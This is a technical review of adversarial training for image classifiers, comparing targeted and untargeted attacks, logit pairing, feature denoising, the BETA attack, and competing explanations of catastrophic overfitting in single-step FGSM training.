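Laugros and colleagues justify it by the idea that networks rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. A targeted attack adds patterns of the target class to the image, so a label that ignores the target contradicts part of what the image contains. They compared labelling rules on 100 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 test images and a 50-layer network:

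| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 65.8% |
| FGSM towards a random class | 68.3% |
| Random class, smoothed labels | 67.1% |
| Random class, target named in the label | 69.4% |

Switching from an untargeted attack to a random target recovered 2.5 points of clean accuracy, and giving the target class some weight in the label recovered another 1.1. Smoothing the label by the same amount without favouring the target did slightly worse than leaving the label unchanged. Which class gets the extra weight therefore seems to matter more than how soft the label is, though a gap of one or two points between single networks is modest evidence. The comparison also covers only clean accuracy, which a gentler attack would be expected to reduce less.

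The full method, M-TLAT, first blends pairs of images and their labels, a technique called Mixup, and then applies the targeted step. Blending made up for the clean accuracy lost to the targeted step. It also improved accuracy on many ordinary corruptions, such as fog and low contrast, where the targeted step alone reduced it.

The results are poor against strong attacks. Laugros and colleagues tested with ten PGD steps at a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) and reported the share of clean accuracy that each network kept. The M-TLAT network kept 8% under untargeted PGD and 45% under PGD aimed at the least-likely class. The network trained with the targeted step and its altered label, but without blending, kept 10% and 74%, or about 7% and 51% accuracy. They acknowledge that FGSM training defends poorly against iterative attacks and suggest training with an iterative attack instead, which they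 had not tried.

The least-likely attack did much less damage than the untargeted attack here, but it did far more damage to the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely examples. The reason is unclear because the networks, budgets and numbers of classes all differ, but a single-step method that looks robust to attacks with one kind of target can fail against attacks with another.

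## Targeted adversaries in multi-step training on ImageNet

Two research groups applied multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet in 2018, using dozens of GPUs. Both trained and tested their networks on targeted attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16, one of the networks classified 41.7% of images correctly under a 100-step attack towards random classes, but only 7.3% under a 100-step untargeted attack.

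### Why the early work used random targets

ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as breeds of dog. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that confusing two of them means little, so accuracy under targeted attacks is a much more meaningful measure on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow followed this advice in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), using targeted attacks for all their adversarial training on ImageNet and for every ImageNet accuracy they reported.

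The advice to use random targets suits robust accuracy poorly, because robust accuracy counts any wrong class as an error. A husky classified as a malamute is an error even if the attack's target was "teapot". With 999 wrong classes to draw from, a random target will rarely be similar to the true class, so the attack may miss the errors that are easiest to cause. To exclude harmless errors, a test would have to measure, instead of robust accuracy, how often the attack reaches its target.

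### Logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues first used Mądry and colleagues' PGD training on an Inception v3 network, with a mixture of clean and attacked images. Training took about six days on 53 GPUs. Accuracy under attack was only 3.9%, although the method had worked on CIFAR-10.

Their remedy, adversarial logit pairing, penalises the network for giving different logits to a clean image x and its attacked version x′:

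loss = J + λ · average of D(z(x), z(x′))

J is the usual adversarial training loss, D measures the distance between the two lists of logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training only teaches the network to label an attacked image of a cat as a cat. The penalty also teaches it to give the attacked image logits similar to those of the original photograph. Kannan and colleagues suggest that this pushes the network to rely on real features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore what the perturbation adds.

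They tested with eight kinds of targeted attack, some single-step and some multi-step, aimed at either a random class or the least-likely one. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of them, at budgets of up to 16:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% |
| Kurakin and colleagues' single-step training | 1.5% |
| PGD | 3.9% |
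| PGD with logit pairing | 27.9% |

The paired network kept a clean accuracy of 72%, which made the result look even better. But none of the attacks took more than ten steps, and no step was larger than 2, so a pixel could move at most 20. The distance from one edge of the budget to the other is 32, so if the random start put a pixel near one edge, the attack couldn't move it to the other.

### What a longer attack did to the claim

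In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first ran the test code that came with it using 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

At a budget of 16, the attack towards random classes reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of images to the attack's target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored roughly zero, so the pairing had only made the attack take longer. Plots of the loss around test images showed a surface that was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's and lower close to the image, which suggests gradient masking.

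The released network's drop to 0.6% accuracy doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published numbers came from other networks, which they hadn't released. Still, the drop makes it clear that a ten-step test is too short for this method.

The kind of target barely mattered in this case, since both attacks reduced accuracy to almost nothing. In their note, Engstrom and colleagues nevertheless object to using targets in training. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they point out that a targeted attack doesn't directly maximise the loss on the true label. Engstrom's co-author Anish Athalye had also co-written the advice that Kannan and colleagues followed. The note restricts that advice to attacks on ImageNet classifiers and says it doesn't apply to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure. A defence that resists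 only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

### Thirty steps towards random classes

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained with a much longer attack. For each image, they picked a target class uniformly at random and took 30 PGD steps of size 1 towards it, within a budget of 16. The attack started from a random point in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. They updated the weights using only attacked images. Training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

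They also added four denoising blocks to the network, because perturbations that are hardly visible in the image cause strong spurious activity in the network's inner layers. In the best version, each block replaces the features at every position with a weighted average over all positions, then processes the result and adds it to the original features. The attack can compute gradients through these blocks, so they don't protect the network by hiding its gradients.

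All the scores under attack below are for random targets. The 100-step figure for the plain network comes from Wang and Zhang, who tested it later:

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The long training attack accounts for most of the improvement over logit pairing, and the blocks add about three points. Xie and colleagues point out that the comparison with logit pairing is loose because the networks differ. Their networks also stayed robust under longer attacks, unlike the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Increasing the attack from 100 to 2,000 steps lowered the plain network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and accuracy was falling very little by the end.

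A larger network of the same kind won a 2018 competition in which the attackers couldn't see the defences. An image counted as correct only if the network correctly classified all 48 attackers' versions of it, at a budget of 32. The network scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%. This is good evidence that the winner resists transferred attacks. But when Xie and colleagues attacked with full access to the weights, they always targeted random classes, so they couldn't have seen how well untargeted attacks would work.

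### The same networks under an untargeted attack

Wang and Zhang ran both kinds of test on ImageNet at a budget of 16, comparing three of their own networks with the plain ResNet-152 of Xie and colleagues. Their training attack took two steps of size 8 towards the most-confusing class, and they also altered the training labels, as in their CIFAR-10 work.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps |
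|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 steps, most-confusing | 58.9% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 45.8% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 2 steps, most-confusing | 61.9% | 18.0% | 6.3% | 45.8% | 26.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 2 steps, most-confusing | 63.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152 (Xie and colleagues) | 30 steps, random | 62.3% | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

On the network trained with random targets, the 100-step untargeted attack caused errors on at least 17,200 validation images (34.4% of the set) where the random-target attack had failed. At this budget, the network has almost no defence against untargeted attacks.

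The two ResNet-152 networks differ by 15.1 points against random targets after 100 steps, and by 0.1 points against the untargeted attack, which is within sampling error. Wang and Zhang offer two possible reasons for the gap on random targets: Xie and colleagues trained on the same kind of attack as the test, and they used about ten times as much computation. The tenfold estimate is consistent with the number of forward and backward passes, which is 31 pairs per batch for Xie and colleagues and 3 for Wang and Zhang.

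The pattern seems to come more from the match between training and test attacks than from extra computation. If the extra computation had improved general robustness, it should have helped against both attacks, but it helped only against the kind used in training. A target drawn from 999 classes is seldom similar to the true class, so the network would have had little training in distinguishing similar classes under attack.

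There are several reasons to be cautious about this reading:

- Both networks are close to zero under the long untargeted attack, where real differences in robustness would show up as small differences in accuracy.
- The networks also trained on different labels. On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD greatly overstated the robustness of a network with altered labels, so the 7.4% may be too high. Xie and colleagues' network could then be the more robust of the two under a better test.
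- The most-confusing network lost 19.9 points against random targets when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, while the other lost 10.8. That could be a sign of some gradient masking after two-step training.

Neither group compared two networks with the same labels and number of attack steps that differed only in the target, which would have settled the question. Wang and Zhang also report that their method did very badly on ImageNet without the altered labels, so the most-confusing target alone wasn't enough there.

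### One random target is a weak test, and many targets are a strong one

Papers seem to disagree about whether targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones. Engstrom and colleagues call an attack that can produce targeted examples stronger than one that can only produce untargeted ones. Wang and Zhang call the untargeted attack much stronger than the random-target one. AutoAttack relies heavily on targeted attacks.

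These positions are compatible because they concern different things. Forcing a network to assign an input to one particular class is harder than forcing any mistake, so an attacker who can do it reliably is more capable. It also follows that a network can resist an attack towards one class and still be easy to fool. An attack that tries many target classes and counts any success does at least as well as an attack towards any one of them.

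Suppose that an attack on some image can reach only five of the 999 wrong classes, and that it causes an error only if it targets one of them. One random target would then succeed about 0.5% of the time, and an attacker would need to try around 130 different random targets for an even chance of success. An attack that starts with the classes the network ranks highest would probably find one of the five almost at once. Real attacks with random targets do better than this, because a step towards a distant class also lowers the true class's score, and a third class can then end up with the highest score.

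The strength of an attack toward a single target class also depends on the network. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the iterative attack toward the least-likely class fooled an undefended ImageNet network far more often than the untargeted one did. That network had so little robustness that the attack could reach even the least plausible class. In the network that Xie and colleagues trained, an attack probably couldn't reach most random classes, and the choice of target made a large difference.

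Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the same attacks on dozens of published defences. The untargeted version used five random restarts, while the targeted version used one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of their PGD attack gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The targeted version of FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation causing an error, gave lower accuracy in 29 of 32.

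The differences for PGD were mostly between one and four points, but reached 12.5 on one CIFAR-10 defence. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since nine runs of 100 steps take 900 pairs of passes, while five restarts take 500. On MNIST, targeted PGD was weaker on six of nine networks, though by at most 1.4 points.

Fixed targets also make FAB practical on ImageNet. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and the target.

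Croce and Hein's survey had one ImageNet network trained against a per-pixel budget. They attacked it at a budget of 4, a quarter of what the 2018 work had used, on 1,000 validation images:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Attack in the original publication | 33.4% |
| Untargeted PGD, their loss, five restarts | 32.0% |
| Untargeted PGD on cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| Targeted PGD, their loss, nine classes | 27.7% |
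| AutoAttack | 27.6% |

With only nine targets, the targeted PGD found nearly everything the full ensemble found. These 2020 figures are for a single network, so they don't show how robust newer ImageNet networks are.

### Training against every wrong class

If searching over targets is the better test, it might also be the better attack for training. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues for this on theoretical grounds. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error (up to a constant), so minimising it is a sound way to train. An attack that maximises it is unsound because it can raise the loss without changing the model's answer, as in the earlier example with one rival and five minor classes.

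Their example matters most when there are many classes. Suppose an attack on a 1,000-class network can reach either of two outcomes. In the first, the network spreads its probability almost evenly, with slightly more than 0.1% on the true class and 0.1% or less on each of the others, so its answer is still right despite a loss of about 6.9. In the second, the true class has just under 50% and one rival just over 50%, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only about 0.69. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would reach the first outcome and miss the misclassification in the second.

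They also construct a small linear classifier in which this happens even though the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss. The three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the input is (0, −1), and the first class is correct. The perturbation can be at most 0.8 long. Moving by (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy, about 0.97, but the logits become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction stays correct. Moving by (0.57, 0.57) gives a lower loss, about 0.92, but the logits become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier now predicts the third class.

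Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the network different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin z_j − z_y over every perturbation in the budget and every wrong class j. If the largest margin is positive, the perturbation that achieves it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no perturbation in the budget is adversarial. This equivalence holds for any network, whereas Gowal and colleagues proved a guarantee for sweeps only for linear models. However, the equivalence assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, and gradient steps on a deep network may not find it.

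The resulting attack is the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA. One training update goes as follows:

1. For every wrong class j, start from a separate random point in the budget.
2. Take T gradient steps that increase z_j − z_y, projecting the image back into the budget after each step.
3. Compare the final images and keep the one with the largest margin.
4. Update the weights to lower the ordinary cross-entropy on that image, with its true label.

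*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the attack in this form, including the random start for each class. Robey and colleagues also describe a smoother variant that trains on the images for all the wrong classes at once and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network at a budget of 8. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images during training, and "last" is the network at the end. The pass counts follow from the nine wrong classes plus one weight update:

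| Training | Pairs of passes per batch | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Automatic step-size PGD, best | Automatic step-size PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 46 | 87.0% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 91 | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 181 | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

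With ten steps each, PGD and BETA training produce about equally robust networks at their best checkpoints, although BETA needs over eight times as many passes. BETA-trained networks are more robust at the end of training because PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then falls as training continues. With BETA, robust accuracy barely declined.

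Robey and colleagues credit the new objective for this, but BETA also runs nine attacks per image while PGD runs one. A PGD baseline with nine restarts would help separate the two explanations. For someone who only wants a robust network, stopping PGD training early gives almost the same result with much less computation. The gain from 20 steps also shrinks from 3.3 points under 40-step PGD to 0.9 under PGD with automatic step sizes, so it is probably smaller than it first appears.

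The case for using BETA to test robustness is stronger. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available, a 30-step version with one start per class came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times as fast. A targeted PGD attack from AutoAttack, also cut to 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine. This suggests that these attacks get most of their strength from searching over classes, and that the exact loss matters less.

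Robey and colleagues didn't run any ImageNet experiments. Taking ten steps towards each of the 999 wrong classes would need 9,990 forward-backward passes per batch before the weight update, compared with 30 for Xie and colleagues' attack. Training a ResNet-152 this way on the same 128 GPUs would take nearly two years. Limiting the search to the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, as AutoAttack does, would cut the number of passes to 90, so training would take about three times as much computation as Xie and colleagues used. That looks feasible, and it would train the network against similar classes, which random targets rarely include.

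## Label information in the perturbation and the collapse of single-step training

Multi-step training on ImageNet took dozens of GPUs, so researchers have kept trying to make single-step training work. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training. Several recent papers attribute this to label information, proposing that the network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation instead of learning to resist it. Label leaking would then cause training to fail as well as inflate test scores. Collapsed networks clearly can infer labels this way, but the evidence that this causes the collapse is much weaker.

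### A sudden loss of robustness

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, starting each attack from the clean image. The network collapsed in the 23rd epoch at a budget of 8, and in the 10th at a budget of 16. At a budget of 8, healthy and collapsed networks compare as follows:

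| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Collapsed | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Someone who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would think that training was going very well.

The collapse is fast. At a budget of 16, Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, recorded a fall from peak robustness to nearly 0% within 18 weight updates. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the drop took about 75 batches. Pan's working definition of the collapse, which can be applied to a training log, is that PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

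The name "catastrophic overfitting" is a little misleading, because the network doesn't overfit to its training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to the weak training attack, since FGSM accuracy jumps on test images too. The paper found the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary.

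Label leaking, as Kurakin and colleagues first defined it, concerns a network at one moment and shows up as higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. Catastrophic overfitting is a fall in multi-step robustness over time. The two often occur together, but not always. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 16 using FGSM with a random start. By the end of training, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network scored 47.4% on FGSM images and 39.4% on clean ones, while the CIFAR-10 network scored 76.6% and 80.8%. The CIFAR-10 network therefore collapsed without the higher accuracy on attacked images that revealed label leaking on ImageNet.

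### Attacking with a deliberately wrong label

He and colleagues suspected that single-step perturbations become useful to the network after the collapse. Earlier work had mostly assumed that they become meaningless, so that the network treats an attacked image much like a clean one. He and colleagues divide an FGSM perturbation into data-information, which comes from the image, and self-information, which comes from the weights and the label. They call learning the self-information "self-fitting", because the network learns from something it produced itself.

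There is no direct way to split a perturbation into these parts, so He and colleagues kept each image fixed and changed the label:

1. Give each image a random label, whatever its true class.
2. Compute the FGSM perturbation that should raise the loss on that random label, and add it to the image.
3. Count how often the network's answer matches the random label.

If the perturbation had no effect, the network would mostly predict the true class, which matches a random label about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. If the attack worked as designed, predictions would match the random label less than 10% of the time, because the step pushes the image away from that label. After the collapse, the match rate was far higher, peaking at more than 90% for the network trained at a budget of 16 and at about 40% for the one trained at 8. For example, if an attack on a photograph of a dog were computed with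 the label "ship", the network trained at 16 would usually classify the image as a ship.

He and colleagues also attacked one test image ten times, once for each class, with gradually longer steps. Short steps lowered the probability of the attacked class, but close to the full budget it rose again, whichever class they had attacked. A curved loss surface produces the same fall and rise, but here it also appears for wrong labels. Training never rewarded the network for classifying a dog as a ship, so the network seems to have learned to recognize an attack on "ship" and to raise the probability of "ship" in response, whatever the image.

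The timing fits less well with label information causing the collapse. Random-label accuracy rose gradually as training continued after the collapse. At a budget of 8, the network had lost all its PGD robustness even though the perturbation's label determined the prediction for well under half of the images.

He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that responds to the label information in the perturbation. They passed all the FGSM training images through the first layer of the ResNet-18, which has 64 channels (filtered copies of the image), and measured how much each channel varied. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more than before and many hardly varied at all. Removing the single most variable channel cut FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy went from 75.9% to 76.3%. The same removal lowered the healthy network's FGSM accuracy by only 2.6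 points.

This is striking evidence that a small part of the network handles the perturbation separately from the picture. PGD accuracy stayed near zero without the channel, though, so this isn't evidence that the channel was masking any robustness. When He and colleagues resumed training after removing it, PGD robustness came back quickly, but the collapse was only delayed. The result was less clear-cut in a wider network, which has only 16 channels in its first layer. Removing one of them lowered the collapsed version's FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and its clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

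### The label pattern on a grey image

He and colleagues computed each perturbation from the image they were attacking, so the label pattern could have differed from image to image. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, looked for a pattern that works on any image. They computed an FGSM perturbation for each class c on a uniform grey image:

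LI_c = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x_grey, c))

They then added these perturbations to other images and calculated two percentages. P_abnormal is the share of cases in which the perturbation for class c raises the probability of c, although an attack on c should lower it. P_dominate is the share in which the network then outputs c. A perturbation that carried no label information would give about 50% and 10%. The table shows averages over several training runs, with the standard deviation, for perturbations computed on different starting images:

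| Source of the perturbation | P_abnormal, budget 16 | P_dominate, budget 16 | P_abnormal, budget 8 | P_dominate, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey (0.5) | 81.8 ± 20.0% | 44.5 ± 27.4% | 53.5 ± 4.1% | 10.5 ± 0.6% |
| Average training image | 81.4 ± 20.5% | 45.5 ± 28.4% | 53.8 ± 4.3% | 10.6 ± 0.7% |
| One test image | 73.1 ± 19.0% | 26.1 ± 15.0% | 51.2 ± 0.5% | 10.1 ± 0.1% |
| Uniform value of 0 | 42.2 ± 32.6% | 20.3 ± 28.6% | 49.9 ± 1.3% | 10.1 ± 0.2% |
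| Random noise | 50.7 ± 2.4% | 11.1 ± 1.7% | 48.7 ± 0.9% | 9.9 ± 0.1% |

At a budget of 16, a pattern from a plain grey image often overrides the content of another image, although the size of the effect varies enormously between runs. At a budget of 8 the effect almost disappears, yet those networks also collapsed. Collapse at 8, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, therefore doesn't require a label pattern that transfers between images. It could still involve patterns that depend on the image, which He and colleagues' test would detect but the grey-image test would not.

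In these runs, P_abnormal rose slowly during early training and jumped when PGD accuracy collapsed. The early rise is some evidence that label information precedes the collapse, at least where the final effect is large.

### Training without the pattern

Pan, Tang and colleagues built a training method, LIET (label information elimination training), on this finding. At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

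1. Compute the pattern LI_c for every class from the grey image, and refresh it every ten batches.
2. Replace a random 10% to 50% of its values with noise from within the budget.
3. For each batch, toss a coin and either add the pattern for each image's true class to that image or subtract it.
4. Compute an FGSM step at the shifted image, and use it to perturb the original.
5. Train on the cross-entropy of the attacked image, plus a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images.

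Adding the pattern half the time and subtracting it the other half should keep the final perturbation from consistently containing it. The method also smooths the labels, by an amount that varies by class or image, and averages the weights over training.

The comparison below uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images and has no step to remove label information.

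| Training | Clean, budget 8 | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Clean, budget 16 | AutoAttack, budget 16 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.98% | 0.00% | 79.75% | 0.00% | 74 |
| FGSM with random start | 73.06% | 42.82% | 66.21% | 0.00% | 74 |
| N-FGSM | 78.79% | 47.97% | 63.09% | 22.50% | 74 |
| NuAT | 80.78% | 50.04% | 91.82% | 0.13% | 128 |
| LIET | 80.61% | 50.01% | 52.72% | 25.22% | 101 |
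| PGD | 82.32% | 48.68% | 70.91% | 20.07% | 354 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.00% | 50.26% | 71.10% | 25.09% | 358 |

At a budget of 8, LIET is a quarter of a point behind PGD training with weight averaging and takes less than a third of the time. This isn't good evidence for the label account, because NuAT does just as well without removing any label pattern. The evidence is better at 16, where NuAT collapses and LIET doesn't. That is also the budget at which the grey-image pattern was strong. LIET stays robust there, but its clean accuracy is 18 points lower than that of averaged PGD training.

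The plain FGSM network in the table scored 38.7% under ten-step PGD and 19.5% under 50 steps, but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Pan, Tang and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images, and here this rule seems to have favoured a network with masked gradients.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small trigger, such as a coloured patch, to some training images and gives them all one label. The trained network then gives that label whenever the trigger is present. "Unlearnable" datasets similarly add a faint pattern to every training image but keep the correct labels, so a network learns the pattern and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak version of this effect, with the FGSM perturbation as the pattern.

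In their main test, Zhao and colleagues keep a running average of the perturbations for each class and add a loss term that favors perturbations that differ from their class average. At a budget of 16 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without this term and 14.8% with it. The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, with a second architecture, and with a second training method. They conclude that the perturbations contain class-specific triggers. But the term also makes the perturbations within a class more varied, so a lack of variety could explain the collapse equally well.

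Other measurements in the same paper fit the trigger idea less well. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes formed distinct groups, but afterwards the groups overlapped completely. If the perturbation had become a signal for the class, the groups should have moved apart. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that a separate path in the network dominates the gradient, and accept that for one of their training methods the class-specific part of the perturbation is marginal. Comparing whole distributions could also miss a weak pattern. Perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a simple trigger should have made them more alike.

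Backdoor removal methods helped. Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed networks for one epoch on clean images, in five variants that differed in which layers they retrained or reset. With FGSM and a random start, four of the variants stayed stable in all three runs and ended at about 15% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return.

Collapsed networks also had some weights that were much larger than the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse, while an ordinary penalty on all weights didn't. The outlier penalty also partly worked on unlearnable data. It raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7% when the added pattern had a strength of 4. At a strength of 8, it raised clean accuracy only from 9.9% to 46.6%, while ordinary adversarial training reached 86.3%.

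### Abnormal examples and fixed step lengths

Some accounts of the collapse don't begin with the label. Lin studies what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, which are images whose loss falls after the attack step. For a random start η and an FGSM step δ, an example is abnormal if

L(x + η, y) > L(x + η + δ, y)

At a budget of 16, a few such examples existed before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next epoch. During the collapse, the count per batch rose from 0 to 70 as robust accuracy fell to nearly zero. Lin describes a vicious circle in which training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. His remedy penalises both their number and the unusual changes in the network's outputs on them.

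Abnormal examples are very close to label leaking, since an attack on the true label has made that label more probable. But the definition does not specify how this happens. The network might recognise the label in the perturbation, or the loss surface might bend, and Lin's counts would be the same in either case.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the fixed step length. They trained a network at a budget of 8, let it collapse, and tested it with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones that go the opposite way. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2 and −6 but stayed high at 6 and −2. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to keep the loss low where the training steps end but does badly in between. Their training method, SORA, draws a random step length for every pixel and shortens the steps when the loss surface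 curves.

The experiment by He and colleagues with one image and ten classes gives the same kind of result, and the label account can explain it too. A short step might add too little of the pattern for the network to recognise, but still enough to do damage.

### Weights that drift while the loss stays flat

In a preprint, Pan studied the weights instead of the images. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at a budget of 8, and every 100 batches saved both the current weights and a running average of the weights, which the training recipe already keeps. Between two successive checkpoints, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The PGD-10 accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

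Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at points along the way. Across 12 pairs of checkpoints, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. On the paths that ended in a collapsed network, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that robustness disappears in a direction along which the training loss barely changes, so gradient descent does little to push the weights back.

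The flat loss may be less impressive than it sounds. The training recipe smooths the labels by 0.4, which with ten classes keeps the cross-entropy above about 1.4 even for a perfect fit, while random guessing gives a loss of 2.3. If Pan measured the loss with smoothed labels, a 7.5% change would be between an eighth and a fifth of that range.

Pan's theory also assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, so that averaging cancels it out. Pan reports that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the case measured above. There the average eventually drifts too, and resetting the weights to it gave at best 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as averaging alone. Steady drift in one direction suggests that each move lowers the loss a little. An easily read label would be one cause of such drift, so the drift and label accounts may well describe the same event.

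### Why random starts and larger noise help

Noise in the attack makes it harder to read the label from the perturbation, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the gradient at some pixel is positive, so the attack should brighten it. Plain FGSM always adds exactly ε. The table compares it with an ordinary random start and with N-FGSM, for which the noise lies between −2ε and 2ε and the step is ε:

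| Attack | Pixels that move in the gradient's direction | Average move in that direction | Standard deviation | Overall length compared with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 1.00ε | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random start | 100% | 0.75ε | 0.32ε | 0.82 |
| Larger noise, no clipping | 75% | 1.00ε | 1.15ε | 1.53 |

With an ordinary random start, every pixel still moves in the direction the gradient gives, and only the amount varies. Larger noise reverses the direction of a quarter of the pixels, which makes the pattern much harder to see. This fits the LIET comparison at a budget of 16, where accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 0.00% with the ordinary random start and 22.50% with N-FGSM, which uses larger noise. The gradient also changes with the starting point, so noise makes the pattern less repeatable.

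Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that random starts help because the noise shortens the perturbation. The last column counts against this explanation, since N-FGSM's perturbation is about 50% longer than plain FGSM's and N-FGSM resists the collapse better. Their explanation may still be right for ordinary random starts at small budgets.

Noise doesn't remove the pattern, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a network can combine weak evidence from all of them. He and colleagues argue that no choice of starting point can prevent the collapse at large enough budgets. At a budget of 16, they started each FGSM step from the result of a seven-step PGD attack instead of random noise, and the network still collapsed, though it sometimes recovered for a while. Pan, Tang and colleagues also suggest that starting points help by disrupting label information. Teymourian and colleagues see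 noise as a way of varying where the steps end. The results so far don't favour either reading.

### Which findings tell the accounts apart

Much of the evidence fits every account of the collapse, because they all predict high FGSM accuracy, near-zero PGD accuracy and a correct-class probability that falls and then rises along the attack direction. Penalties on outputs, outlying weights and abnormal examples have all prevented the collapse in at least some settings, as have adding noise and removing the label pattern. These remedies don't show which account is right either, because each one changes several things at once.

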